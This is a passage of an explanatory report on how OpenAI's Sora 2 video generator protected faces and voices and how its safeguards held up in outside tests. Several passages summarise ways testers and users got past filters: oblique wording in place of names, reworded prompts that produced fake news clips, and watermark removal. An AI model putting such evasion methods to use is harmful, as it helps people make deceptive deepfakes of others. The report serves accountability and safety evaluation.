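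It is unclear whether that promise covered Sora 2. The framework applies to any "frontier model" OpenAI releases that has a plausible chance of reaching one of the danger thresholds, but its examples are language models. The advisory group settles unclear cases. OpenAI could reasonably have decided that a video generator had no such chance, in which case the framework required no public explanation. But the Sora 2 card does not record that decision either.

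## How are people's faces and voices supposed to be protected?

A video generator can get a person's face from a recording, a photograph or what the model learned in training, and each route needs a different safeguard. OpenAI required consent before Sora users could put one another into videos, blocked requests for public figures, restricted the use of photographs and marked the finished files. Once a clip leaves the app, the person in it depends for protection on YouTube, TikTok or whichever site it reaches.

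In a hypothetical case, a teacher named Ana has recorded a cameo, and her friend Ben wants a ten-second clip in which she confesses to selling exam answers. Their friends would know it was a joke, but a parent at her school might not.

### Consent through a cameo

To record a cameo, users read a short string of numbers aloud, turned their heads in various directions and gave a brief voice sample, according to NDTV. A reviewer for Android Authority finished the face scan in less than ten seconds.

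A photograph of Ana can't read out numbers or turn its head on request, so these steps make it harder for someone else to enrol her. Axios described them as a precaution against impersonation. They suggest that a live person with Ana's face is in front of the camera, but they don't establish her name, and none of these accounts mentions an identity document. Her name matters less here than it would at a bank, because Sora needed permission from the owner of the face. But the recording can't show whether somebody pressured her into making it.

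Ana then chose who could use her cameo. OpenAI's *Characters*, a product page that uses the feature's later name, lists four settings: only herself, people she approved, "mutuals" (users who follow each other) and everyone. Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* lists another setting for the characters that users could create from October 2025, which allowed everyone except users the creator excluded.

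When Ben tagged Ana in a prompt, Sora only had to check whether her settings allowed him to use her cameo. It didn't have to interpret the scene, so there was little room for error. But the setting controls who can use the cameo regardless of what they want it for, so if Ana had chosen mutuals, Ben qualified whatever scene he had in mind.

At launch, users had almost no control over what others did with their cameos, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI added restrictions about a week later, as *Sora provides better control over videos featuring your AI self* reported. Ana could then write instructions for her cameo, such as never to appear in violent or political videos. OpenAI's account of the launch safeguards also mentions such preferences, but it calls cameos "characters", so the company must have revised the text after launch.

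OpenAI later offered a "strict mode", which Ana had to switch on. It limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to her appearance, and kept traits such as her religion and gender presentation broadly the same. The product page describes it as applying tighter guardrails to users she doesn't follow, so they apparently would not have applied to Ben, whom she follows.

Both controls depend on software recognising what is wrong with a scene. Ben's clip contains no violence or politics, and Ana may not have thought to forbid confessions. Some misuse also looks innocent. In *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, Willison describes how the journalist Katie Notopoulos opened her cameo to everyone and a stranger made a video of her looking pregnant. She found that his whole profile consisted of similar videos of women, which she recognised as fetish content. Willison doubts that a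 classifier could protect people from the enormous range of such material.

Ana could see and delete any video that included her, even a draft that Ben hadn't posted. Axios reported that she would also get a notice and could approve the use, but OpenAI's descriptions mention only reviewing, deleting and reporting. If Ben didn't need her approval, he could post the clip before she saw it. But OpenAI stopped users from downloading drafts with a character in them, so he couldn't save the file from the app until he had posted it.

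Ana could withdraw permission at any time. In March 2026 OpenAI added that blocking an account would stop its owner from using her character. The earlier text had mentioned only her profile and direct messages. Neither withdrawing permission nor blocking Ben affects a copy he has already saved. OpenAI promised to permanently delete all data associated with people's use of Sora after any final period for exporting it, which should include Ana's recording and the scans of people's faces and voices.

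### Public figures, the dead and imitated voices

Ben could instead have tried to get a confession from a famous politician by typing the politician's name. The first Sora's software replaced such names in prompts with descriptions of the person's specific attributes, so the model might draw a stranger who fitted the description. OpenAI also used a filter that flagged attempts to show individuals in harmful or misleading ways.

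Users can get around filters that look for names by describing a famous person without naming them. Red teamers exploited a similar gap in 2024 by using metaphors and suggestive wording that left the model to infer what they meant. OpenAI therefore also checked finished videos for possible misuse of a likeness, but it didn't explain how the classifier recognised a face. A classifier needs examples of a face to recognise whose it is, and a company can collect them for presidents and film stars but not for every teacher. Being unknown gives Ana some protection, because typing her name won't produce her face unless the model learned it in training.

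OpenAI exempted cameos from Sora 2's block on real people, so celebrities could opt in like anyone else. Android Authority's reviewer found Altman and well-known YouTubers in the feed, so a famous face in a Sora clip was not in itself evidence that a filter had failed.

OpenAI clarified its rule for dead public figures in October 2025, after complaints from the family of Martin Luther King Jr. It said there were "strong free speech interests" in showing them, but that their representatives could ask it to exclude them, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). Sora could therefore show dead public figures unless a representative opted out, whereas living people had to opt in. The rule didn't protect dead people whose estates didn't know about Sora or who had no one to act for them.

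Voices are harder to protect than faces. Sora 2 scanned transcripts of the speech it generated, which record the words but not who seems to be speaking them. The scan could catch a spoken threat but would miss a perfect imitation of a newsreader giving the weather forecast. OpenAI also blocked requests for music that imitated living artists, accepted takedown requests from creators, and acknowledged that "perfect protections are difficult" for sound. It described no check that compared generated speaking voices with those of real people. If a user's voice came from a cameo, the cameo's permissions covered both the voice and the face.

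### Photographs of real people

If Ana never recorded a cameo, Ben's easiest alternative was to upload a photograph of her, which gives the model a face that may not be in its training data. Between December 2024 and March 2026, OpenAI went from blocking nearly all such uploads to relying on a promise from the uploader.

At first only a small set of invited testers could make videos of people, as ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* reported. Other customers got a message that any upload containing people would fail and use no credits. One subscriber quoted it in *Sora not allowing image with 'people'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, and complained that such a broad block made Sora nearly useless. The software checked whether the picture contained a person, so it stopped customers from animating themselves as well as strangers, and nobody could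 get past it by lying about consent.

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) also forbade users to edit pictures of any real person without their explicit consent. A company can penalise someone after they break such a rule, but the rule doesn't stop them from uploading the picture.

In September 2025, OpenAI restricted photos of realistic people and expected users who wanted a friend in a video to use the friend's cameo. By 23 March 2026, it accepted photos of family and friends if the uploader attested to having consent and the right to upload the picture. OpenAI said it wanted to allow "more creative expression and connection" as it strengthened Sora's guardrails.

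Under the September rule, Ana could keep herself out of Sora by not recording a cameo, as long as the filters worked. But under the March rule, Ben could tick the box without asking her. OpenAI promised people with characters that they could see and delete every video they appeared in, but it described nothing similar for people in photographs, so Ana would have had to come across the video and report it. OpenAI's stricter filters for videos made from photographs could block nudity or violence, but they couldn't verify Ben's promise.

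### Marks on the finished file

Provenance measures help people find out where a video came from, but they don't stop anyone from making one. They differ in who can use them and how easily they are lost when a video is copied.

| Measure | Who can check it | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | Any viewer | Cropping, blurring or painting over it |
| C2PA metadata | Anyone with software that reads it | Screen recording, or a site that strips it on upload |
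| Invisible mark in the picture or sound, such as Google's SynthID | Anyone with access to the matching detector | Heavy editing |
| Developer's internal search | The developer's staff | Heavy editing, or nobody reporting the clip |

Sora's visible watermark moved around the picture, so Ben couldn't remove it by cropping one corner. By March 2026 it also included the name of the user who made the clip, which would lead viewers to Ben's account. But people had found ways around the watermark within a week of the app's launch, and Peebles said the company was working to improve it.

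OpenAI let paying customers of the first Sora download clips without the visible watermark. This suited film-makers, who need clean footage, but it left ordinary viewers with no visible sign that a clip was AI-generated. OpenAI ended that option when it launched Sora 2, but later made an exception for ChatGPT Pro users, who could download an unmarked video if theirs was the only character in it. That may be partly why OpenAI changed its promise from a watermark on "all" videos to one on "many". The exception carries little risk for other people's likenesses, but a user could still pass off a fake video of themselves doing something heroic as real.

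C2PA metadata is a signed record of where a file came from. The developer's software writes the record, calculates a short code from the file's contents, and signs both with a secret key. Software that reads the record can recalculate the code to confirm that nobody has changed the file since, so a valid signature is strong evidence of a clip's origin. But if Ben films his screen, the new file has no record. Most genuine videos don't have one either, so a missing record doesn't show whether a video is real.

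Google's SynthID marks a video by making tiny changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a trained detector can find. Because the mark is part of the picture and sound, it can survive compression, cropping and screen recording far better than metadata does. But failing to find the mark is weak evidence that a clip is real, because the clip may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID. OpenAI said that Sora videos carried "invisible provenance signals", but the Sora 2 system card lists only metadata, the visible watermark and internal tools, so it is unclear whether Sora's pictures contained a mark like SynthID's.

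OpenAI's internal search tool can work even when a clip has lost every mark. OpenAI said in 2024 that the tool used technical attributes of its generated videos to help verify whether a clip came from Sora, and it later added a search for sound. Its investigators could use the tool to trace the stranger's copy of Ben's video to Sora. OpenAI claimed "high accuracy" but published no error rate. Ana, her school and journalists can't run the search. In 2024 OpenAI hoped to test the tool with charities and research organisations, but it still called the tool internal in March 2026. If OpenAI's deletion of Sora data includes the records the tool searches, the company won't be able to trace old clips this way.

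### Likeness detection on YouTube and TikTok

Now suppose Ben posts the clip on Sora, and a stranger removes the watermark and uploads a copy to YouTube. Ana can delete the original from Sora, but only YouTube or the stranger can take down the copy.

YouTube began developing a tool for such cases in 2024 with Creative Artists Agency, which represents celebrities, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). The tool searches new uploads for the faces of people who have enrolled, much as YouTube's Content ID system searches for copyrighted material. YouTube explains on its help page that people must provide a government-issued ID and a short video of their face to enrol. This identity check is stricter than the one described for Sora. Without it, someone could enrol with another person's face and use the tool to find videos of that person.

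YouTube scans each new video once, so if the stranger uploaded the clip before Ana enrolled, it may never appear in her list. To find her, the system has to detect the face of everyone in a video, including children, though YouTube says it immediately discards the data on faces that don't match an enrolled person's. Ana has to give Google a record of her face before it will look for copies, and YouTube can keep her data for up to three years after she last signs in, unless she withdraws from the scheme or deletes her account.

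The tool may also list genuine footage of her, which she can't have removed under YouTube's privacy rules. If a match is fake, she can ask YouTube to remove it. YouTube then considers whether the video is realistic, whether it carries an AI label and whether viewers can identify her, according to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators*. It also makes exceptions for parody and satire. Ben's clip looks real but began as a joke, so the outcome is hard to predict. YouTube has said that "detection does not guarantee removal", according to MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18*.

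Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, told Axios that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal because most were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". That is plausible for people who make a living from publicity, since a clip can bring them new viewers. But the same clip could get a teacher fired. The number of requests also doesn't show how many fakes the tool missed.

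The tool also arrived too late for most Sora users. In September 2025, two weeks before OpenAI launched the app, YouTube announced that it was opening the tool to everyone in its Partner Program, which lets creators earn money from their videos, according to Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025). That made 4 million creators eligible. In March 2026 YouTube added a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists, according to its post *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*. Other adults had to wait until May, about three weeks after the Sora app closed. While the app was open, someone like Ana would have had to find the video herself and file an ordinary privacy complaint.

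Matching still relied on faces in October 2026, so the tool would miss a clip that used Ana's voice but showed her only from behind. Stout (2026) reported in *Made on YouTube 2026* that YouTube planned to add matching for speaking voices later in the year and to let people enrol on their phones.

TikTok started later and was testing its own likeness detection tool in July 2026 (Priyadarshini, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*, 2026). Only a small group of American creators could use it to find and report videos or accounts that copied them (Benja, *TikTok teston shërbimin e ri për mbrojtjen e krijuesve nga rikrijimet*, 2026). On 20 November, the company launched a version for public figures around the world, ahead of European elections in 2027 (CP24, *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*, 2026). Politicians and officials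 prove their identity through an outside service and can then receive notifications (Kitson, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, 2026).

Ana is neither a politician nor an official, but she could use a second tool that TikTok launched for all its users. It covers only videos made in apps owned by TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance (Chen, 2026, *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections*), so it wouldn't identify a clip from Sora. TikTok adopted the C2PA standard in 2024 and could in principle read the metadata in the file that Ben downloaded. If the stranger's copy has lost that metadata, Ana can't report the video until she comes across it or hears about it from someone else.

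## Did Sora's safeguards hold after launch?

Some of Sora's safeguards worked well. In one early test, OpenAI's block on public figures stopped every simple request for a famous person. Other safeguards did badly. Testers easily made fake news reports, and they got harmful videos using accounts registered to young teenagers. Some of the most criticised videos broke no rules, and many clips lost their markings once they left the app.

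These problems need different fixes. OpenAI could improve a filter that failed, but a better filter won't help if the rules permit the video or another website removes the label.

| Promise at launch | What happened | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| No public figures without their consent | Users made videos of a living actor | The safeguard failed |
| No real people without their consent | Users made insulting videos of dead public figures | The rule never covered the case; OpenAI later changed it |
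| Users decide who can use their cameo | A stranger made fetish videos from a cameo open to everyone | The rule never covered the case |
| No misleading others | Testers made fake news reports in minutes | The safeguard failed |
| A visible watermark on every video | People removed it from downloaded clips | It worked in the app but not once the clip left; OpenAI later changed the rule |
| C2PA metadata in every file | Eight social platforms stripped it | It worked in the app but not once the clip left |
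| Limits on what teenagers can make | Teenage accounts made videos of drug use and school shootings | The safeguard failed |
| A feed suitable for teenagers | The app recommended racist and violent clips to them | The safeguard failed; OpenAI later changed the rule |
| No photos of real people | OpenAI accepted them by March 2026 | OpenAI changed the rule |

No outside test gives a failure rate for the whole app. Testers chose requests they expected to cause trouble, and journalists wrote about the videos that shocked people. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how many videos the filters had blocked or users had published. The tests therefore show which harmful videos people could make, but not how common those videos were.

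### Living public figures

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show 15 politicians, technology leaders and other famous people at a protest. Sora depicted none of them unless the testers tagged the person's cameo, according to *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), 2025). ChatGPT's image generator depicted about half, and xAI's Grok allowed all of them. OpenAI told CJR that it was stricter with Sora because realistic video and sound raise greater concerns about deception.

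OpenAI had tightened Sora's restrictions in the days before the article appeared on 9 October 2025, so the app may have been easier to misuse at launch. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, used more sophisticated methods to get past the block within a day of the release. The company has a commercial interest in showing that deepfakes are easy to make, but OpenAI later acknowledged that the block had failed in ordinary use too.

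That acknowledgement concerned Bryan Cranston, the star of the television series *Breaking Bad*. Users had made videos with his face and voice without his consent, and he reported this to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. On 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union, two large talent agencies and an agents' association. In the statement, which SAG-AFTRA (2025) published, OpenAI said that from the start it had required people to opt in, expressed regret for the "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails.

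This is the clearest failure of a safeguard in Sora's history, because OpenAI agreed that its rule covered the case and that its software had not enforced it. The statement didn't give the number of videos or explain what had gone wrong. Cranston said he was grateful for the improvements, and the union's president, Sean Astin, called the outcome a "positive resolution". Neither cited a test of the new guardrails.

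The two agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, had opted their clients out of Sora earlier that month. United Talent Agency called the app "exploitation, not innovation" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). The rule required living people to opt in, so the agencies should not have needed to opt their clients out. Either they did not trust the block or OpenAI had not made the rule clear.

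OpenAI seems to have repaired some gaps quickly. On 10 October, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, got Sora to generate videos resembling the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The same request failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October, according to NewsGuard's report *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025). The analysts' attempts to depict Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed.

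OpenAI also promised in the joint statement to respond quickly to complaints from anyone, famous or not, but Cranston had a union and an agency to press his case. In its report on the app's closure, the Associated Press said OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures only after an outcry from the union and families of the dead.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead people

OpenAI's likeness rules at launch did not cover dead celebrities and "historical figures", according to *Dream machine* (2026), a work on AI and the creative economy. Users made fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. showed him stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from the police and making racist remarks. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reports that such clips spread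 widely on social media.

Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate complained, and on 16 October, 16 days after the launch, the estate and OpenAI jointly announced that the company was blocking videos of him. OpenAI also agreed to take down existing videos, according to NPR (2025), but it could remove them only from its own service. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reported that other estates could ask for the same protection.

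The system card had left it unclear whether the block on "real people" covered the dead. OpenAI called the videos of Cranston unintentional, but in its response to King's estate it defended a free speech interest in showing historical figures, while giving families a way to stop such depictions. This suggests that OpenAI had not meant its filters to block the King videos.

The free speech argument has some force, because film-makers and satirists have always portrayed the dead, and a rule requiring an heir's permission would also stop a respectful history lesson. King's daughter Bernice replied that many of the clips "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness". She pointed out that her father had not been an elected official and that his image was not public property. Her objection is strongest against realistic clips that show him committing crimes or making racist remarks,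 because viewers may mistake them for real footage.

Other families were unhappy too. Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, had already asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that OpenAI had not explained who counted as a historical figure or whether it would decide each request separately.

### Cameos open to everyone

Katie Notopoulos, the journalist shown in the pregnancy-fetish video Willison discussed, had allowed everyone to use her cameo. OpenAI's consent check therefore worked as designed, but it did not cover what people used her face for.

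It is harder to say whether the filter for sexual content also failed, because a video of a clothed pregnant woman might not count as a violation in OpenAI's tests, even if the person who made it had a sexual purpose.

OpenAI added written restrictions for cameos about a week after the launch, and later the optional strict mode. Notopoulos could then have forbidden pregnancy scenes, but only if she had thought of them beforehand. Limiting the cameo to people she had approved would have protected her better, but it would have meant giving up the openness that OpenAI was encouraging.

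### Fake news reports

Rubinson and Chomnalez describe the most detailed outside test of Sora's ability to produce deceptive videos. On 14 October, two NewsGuard analysts took 20 false claims that had spread online in the previous three weeks and asked Sora for a video of each. If Sora blocked a request, they reworded it up to twice. They got videos for 16 of the 20 claims, including 11 on the first attempt.

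Most of the videos looked like television news, with a presenter reading out the false claim. Others showed the invented event itself, such as an election official in Moldova destroying ballots. In one, a supposed Coca-Cola spokesperson announced that the company was ending its sponsorship of the Super Bowl, though Coca-Cola does not sponsor the event. Five of the claims had come from Russian influence operations, and Sora made videos for all five. It refused all requests for four other claims, two of which concerned health, but the analysts couldn't tell why it blocked only those four.

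The 80% figure depends partly on how NewsGuard chose the claims. It left out six recent claims about named public officials because Sora's rules already blocked videos of such people. If Sora had blocked all six, including them would have lowered the success rate to 16 of 26, or 62%. Rewording the prompts also raised the rate, though someone trying to spread a hoax would probably try more than once too.

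OpenAI had reported that its filters caught 95.52% of violating political persuasion. Both results can be true because a fake Coca-Cola announcement isn't political persuasion. OpenAI had also said in its system card that classifiers often can't detect deception because it depends on context, so it relied on its usage rules, watermarks and metadata to deal with much of the deceptive material.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Niko Felix, told NewsGuard that the company prohibited misleading others through impersonation, scams or fraud and acted when it detected misuse. He did not mention any change to the filters in response to the test. The usage policy then in force explicitly banned "generating or promoting disinformation", but the version that took effect on 29 October instead banned using the tools to "manipulate or deceive people". ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful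 and Violent Outputs*, a report by an American organisation that fights antisemitism, describes both versions. The new wording still covers a deliberate hoax, but it puts more weight on the user's intent, which is harder for software to judge than whether a claim is false.

Sora clips misled people outside the tests. NewsGuard found three that users had cited as proof that police had pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters in early October. Together, the clips drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok. On 14 October, Sora refused the analysts' request for a video of the National Guard doing something similar. OpenAI may have tightened the filter by then, or the people who made the viral clips may have worded their requests differently.

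### Watermarks and metadata outside the app

All three viral clips still had the Sora watermark, but many viewers believed them anyway. A watermark only helps people who notice it and know what it means. NewsGuard also removed the watermark from a clip in about four minutes for free, leaving a slight blur. Felix did not answer NewsGuard's question about this and instead pointed to the metadata and OpenAI's internal search tools.

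OpenAI put C2PA metadata into Sora's video files. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test in which reporters made a clip with Sora, confirmed that it contained the metadata and posted it on eight large platforms. All eight removed the metadata, which suggests that doing so was routine, although the reporters tested only one clip. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip wasn't real, but the notice was in a description they had to open and didn't mention AI.

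OpenAI could not force other companies to keep the metadata, but it belonged to the group behind the standard, as did Google, Meta and TikTok. When OpenAI launched Sora, it called metadata one of its "concrete protections", although the protection largely depended on platforms that did not yet support it. OpenAI, Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond to The Washington Post's questions. Google said adoption would take time.

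Platforms became better at labelling OpenAI's videos over the next few months. That autumn Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, shared 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. When it repeated the test in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

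Those averages cover several companies' generators. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news technical-standards body IPTC, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything in the test made with OpenAI's models. This was an improvement on the previous October, when LinkedIn and Pinterest had shown viewers no labels, but it came only weeks before the Sora app closed. TikTok and Instagram, where the pepper-spray clips had gone viral, still failed to label most of the AI material in the test.

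The problem of unlabelled fakes extended beyond Sora. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes a TikTok video that drew more than 3 million views in a few days without an AI label. In it, an imitation of Trump's voice berated his Cabinet. Platforms still relied mainly on users to disclose when they had used AI in the videos they posted.

People who asked a chatbot whether a Sora video was real would usually have got the wrong answer. NewsGuard showed three chatbots 20 Sora videos based on false claims. Grok failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Google's Gemini 78%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. NewsGuard observed that a visible watermark seemed to prompt the chatbots to check a video's claims more thoroughly. OpenAI had never said ChatGPT could recognise Sora's videos,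 so it broke no promise. But it kept its own search tool internal, which left the public without a reliable way to check a clip that had lost its markings.

Accounts conflict on whether videos made through Sora's developer interface carry C2PA metadata. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that they had neither the metadata nor a watermark. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content, found the metadata but no visible watermark in a video made with Sora 2 on OpenAI's website for developers. OpenAI may have added the metadata in the meantime. Google's detector found no SynthID mark in that video, though the picture could still contain an invisible signal that the tool can't read.

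OpenAI had promised a visible watermark on every video only "at launch", and it did not cite the removal tools as a reason for its later exceptions. Determined users could already remove the watermark, so the exceptions mostly affected people who would not have bothered to remove it.

### Violence and hate

ADL ran the same 50 hateful or extremist prompts through four video generators between 11 August and 6 October 2025. Sora 2 refused 30 of them, while Google's Veo 3 refused 10, Hedra's Character-3 refused 2 and the first Sora refused none. ADL had shown OpenAI some of these prompts earlier in the year, and Sora 2 blocked several of them. OpenAI evidently improved its filters between the two versions, and outside testing seems to have helped.

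A refusal rate of 60% is still far below the 96.82% that OpenAI reported for extremism and hate, but OpenAI measured the share of rule-breaking videos that its filters caught, while ADL counted refused requests. If Sora turned a hateful request into a harmless video, ADL counted the request as getting through, but OpenAI's measure would not count it as a miss. ADL also included obscure references to extremist groups and mass shooters, which a filter can't recognise unless it has been trained to.

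Sora 2 depicted a well-known antisemitic conspiracy theory in a video of a visibly Jewish man operating a machine that controls the weather. Researchers who spoke to the Guardian made videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, and one called the guardrails "not real", according to RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025), an Australian university's newsletter on misinformation.

From mid-October, an account on X posted dozens of Sora videos of women and girls being strangled, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled*. TikTok accounts posted similar clips. The filters failed, since OpenAI's policies prohibited such violence and the videos showed it explicitly. In OpenAI's test, violence had the lowest catch rate of the six categories.

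A gap in the rules may also have helped some hateful videos spread. RMIT reports that a civil rights group blamed the spread of racist, homophobic and misogynistic clips on the lack of an explicit ban on "targeted hate". But the ADL read OpenAI's general ban on promoting harm as covering hate. If users and moderators read the rule differently, they would disagree about which videos to remove.

When OpenAI tightened other filters in early October, it also blocked harmless requests. The app rejected a 404 Media reporter's request for a video of Dracula visiting Paris as too similar to someone else's content, although the character is out of copyright.

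In November the consumer group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw public access to Sora 2, both in the app and through the developer interface. Its *Urgent Demand to Remove the Sora 2 AI Video Tool* called the product "either inherently unsafe or lacking in needed guardrails". OpenAI kept Sora 2 available. In a statement about a trade group's separate copyright complaint, the company said it was "learning from how people are using Sora 2" (quoted in Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025).

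### How users treated the rules

Sora users helped one another evade the filters but also objected to misuse by others. In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) analysed 254 comments on 41 Sora videos. Each video had at least ten comments, and the team left out very short remarks. Two researchers labelled the comments by subject, and the whole team agreed on four themes: judging whether a video looked real, learning to make videos, doubting what was real, and disputing the platform's rules.

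Some users found the moderation inconsistent or hard to understand, and shared ways around it. Others told people not to make disrespectful videos or misuse real people's faces. This gave OpenAI some unpaid help with moderation, but comments appear only after a video is public and can't remove it.

Several commenters said they had forgotten that a video was AI-generated, even though almost everything in the app was. Others predicted that their mothers or people on Facebook would believe the clips, especially if somebody removed the watermark. These comments fit the evidence from the viral pepper-spray videos.

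Shen and colleagues can show that these attitudes existed but not how common they were. The 41 videos had at least 410 comments, so the team analysed at most 62% of them. Videos that attract discussion are also more likely to be startling or disputed than an ordinary clip made for a few friends.

### Teenage accounts

OpenAI promised stricter limits on what teenagers could make and a feed suitable for them. The campaign group Ekō tested both promises with four new accounts registered to boys and girls aged 13 and 14, according to Futurism's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings*. Its researchers used simple requests to make 22 harmful videos, which showed drug use, children with guns in school hallways and scenes that suggested self-harm.

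Ekō's researchers could see harmful material without making any videos. *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (21 November 2025) reports that the app recommended antisemitic caricatures, racist jokes and simulated sexual violence within minutes of sign-up. These recommendations are stronger evidence of failure than the 22 videos, because the researchers set out to make harmful videos, while the app itself selected what appeared in the feed.

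The number of failed attempts would show how hard the researchers had to try. A personal blog, flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Sora 2*, attributes a success rate of 61% to Ekō's full report. If that rate refers to the same 22 videos, the researchers made about 36 attempts:

22 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 36

The sample is small and comes from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, and the 61% figure is second-hand. Still, OpenAI had promised to apply its filters more strictly to these accounts than to adults' accounts, and simple requests should not have produced even one video of a school shooting.

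Ekō also found that some videos showed Black boys as armed or aggressive even though the request had not mentioned race. OpenAI published no tests for this kind of bias. A filter that checks each clip separately would have trouble detecting it, since the harm comes partly from the pattern across many clips.

A month earlier, Common Sense Media (2025), an American organisation that reviews media for families, had rated Sora an "unacceptable risk" for teenagers, a more severe rating than the "high risk" it gave ChatGPT. Its reviewers found that Sora made cheerful videos about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders without offering crisis resources. They also found it easy to get around the measures meant to stop people from downloading videos of someone else's cameo, so a classmate could take a humiliating clip out of the app.

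Some of this criticism was about protections OpenAI had never promised. Parents could turn off the personalised feed, continuous scrolling and direct messages, much as OpenAI had said. But they could not see what their children made or who could use their children's cameos, and they received no alerts about worrying material. Telling parents more would have helped them notice some dangers, but it would also have reduced teenagers' privacy.

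OpenAI revised its promises about teenagers in March 2026 but did not publish a new test of the protections, so outsiders could not tell whether it had fixed the problems that Ekō and Common Sense Media found.

### Depression in the app and the developer interface

One experiment suggests that the app could change a sensitive request instead of blocking it. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*, Flathers, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave Sora 2 the one-word prompt "Depression" 100 times between 21 and 28 November 2025, 50 times in the app and 50 through the developer interface. Two researchers independently recorded each video's story, setting, objects and people.

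| | App | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Videos that moved from depression towards recovery | 39 of 50 (78%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Average number of cuts between scenes | 3.10 | 0.76 |
| Average motion, in pixels per frame | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Change in brightness per second, on a scale of 0 to 255 | +2.90 | −0.18 |

The difference in recovery stories is 64 percentage points, far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. Nearly all the videos in both sets showed a person alone and looking down, usually a young adult, often with rain, a window or a hooded sweatshirt in the scene.

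Both routes used the same basic filters, according to Flathers and colleagues, but the app also processed the user's prompt before it reached the model. This extra step plausibly added a hopeful ending. OpenAI may have designed it as a precaution for vulnerable viewers, or it may have wanted livelier videos in general, which would also explain the additional cuts and movement. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because it used only one prompt and had no neutral subject, such as "Breakfast", for comparison. The app's clips were also two seconds shorter, and all came from one new account.

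It isn't clear that the hopeful endings protected anyone. A person with depression might find them encouraging, or might feel worse when their own illness doesn't lift as quickly as it does in a ten-second video. Flathers and colleagues warn clinicians that such videos reflect the training data and the product's design, not medical knowledge.

The experiment also suggests that tests of Sora run only through the developer interface may not reflect the app's output. A researcher who used only that interface would have concluded that Sora rarely gave videos about depression a hopeful ending, but most of the app's videos had one.

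## How did Google and Meta bring video generation to their users?

Google and Meta could add video generators to apps that people already opened every day, while OpenAI had to persuade people to install a new app to use Sora 2. Google withheld its first video model in 2022, opened a later one to users from a waitlist in 2024, and by May 2026 was offering video generation free to adults on YouTube. Meta published research on two models without releasing either, then launched a feed of AI videos. In July 2026 it released an image generator with a feature that could use strangers' Instagram photos, and withdrew the feature three days later.

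### Why Google held back Imagen Video

Google presented Imagen Video in October 2022 with sample clips but did not let outsiders use the model. Stuff's *Google withholds public access to Imagen Video AI amid misuse fears* (2022) describes the output as looping clips of 1,280 × 720 pixels at 24 frames a second. *VideoCrafter1* (2023), a paper on an openly available video model, classifies Imagen Video as a cascade, a chain of networks in which the first makes a small, rough clip and the later ones enlarge it and fill in frames.

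In *Imagen Video*, the page that accompanied the samples, Ho explained that Google had filtered both prompts and finished videos in internal trials, much as OpenAI later did for Sora. The trials suggested that filters could catch much of the violent and explicit material. Google was more worried about what the model had learned. It had trained the model on 14 million captioned videos and 60 million captioned images from an internal collection, plus LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images from the web, and it described some of this data as "problematic". Stereotypes were hard to detect and filter. Google decided not to release the model or its code "until these concerns are mitigated".

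A filter that checks each clip separately can miss a stereotype, as it can miss the bias that Ekō later found in Sora's videos. So Google had a more specific reason for waiting than a general fear of misuse.

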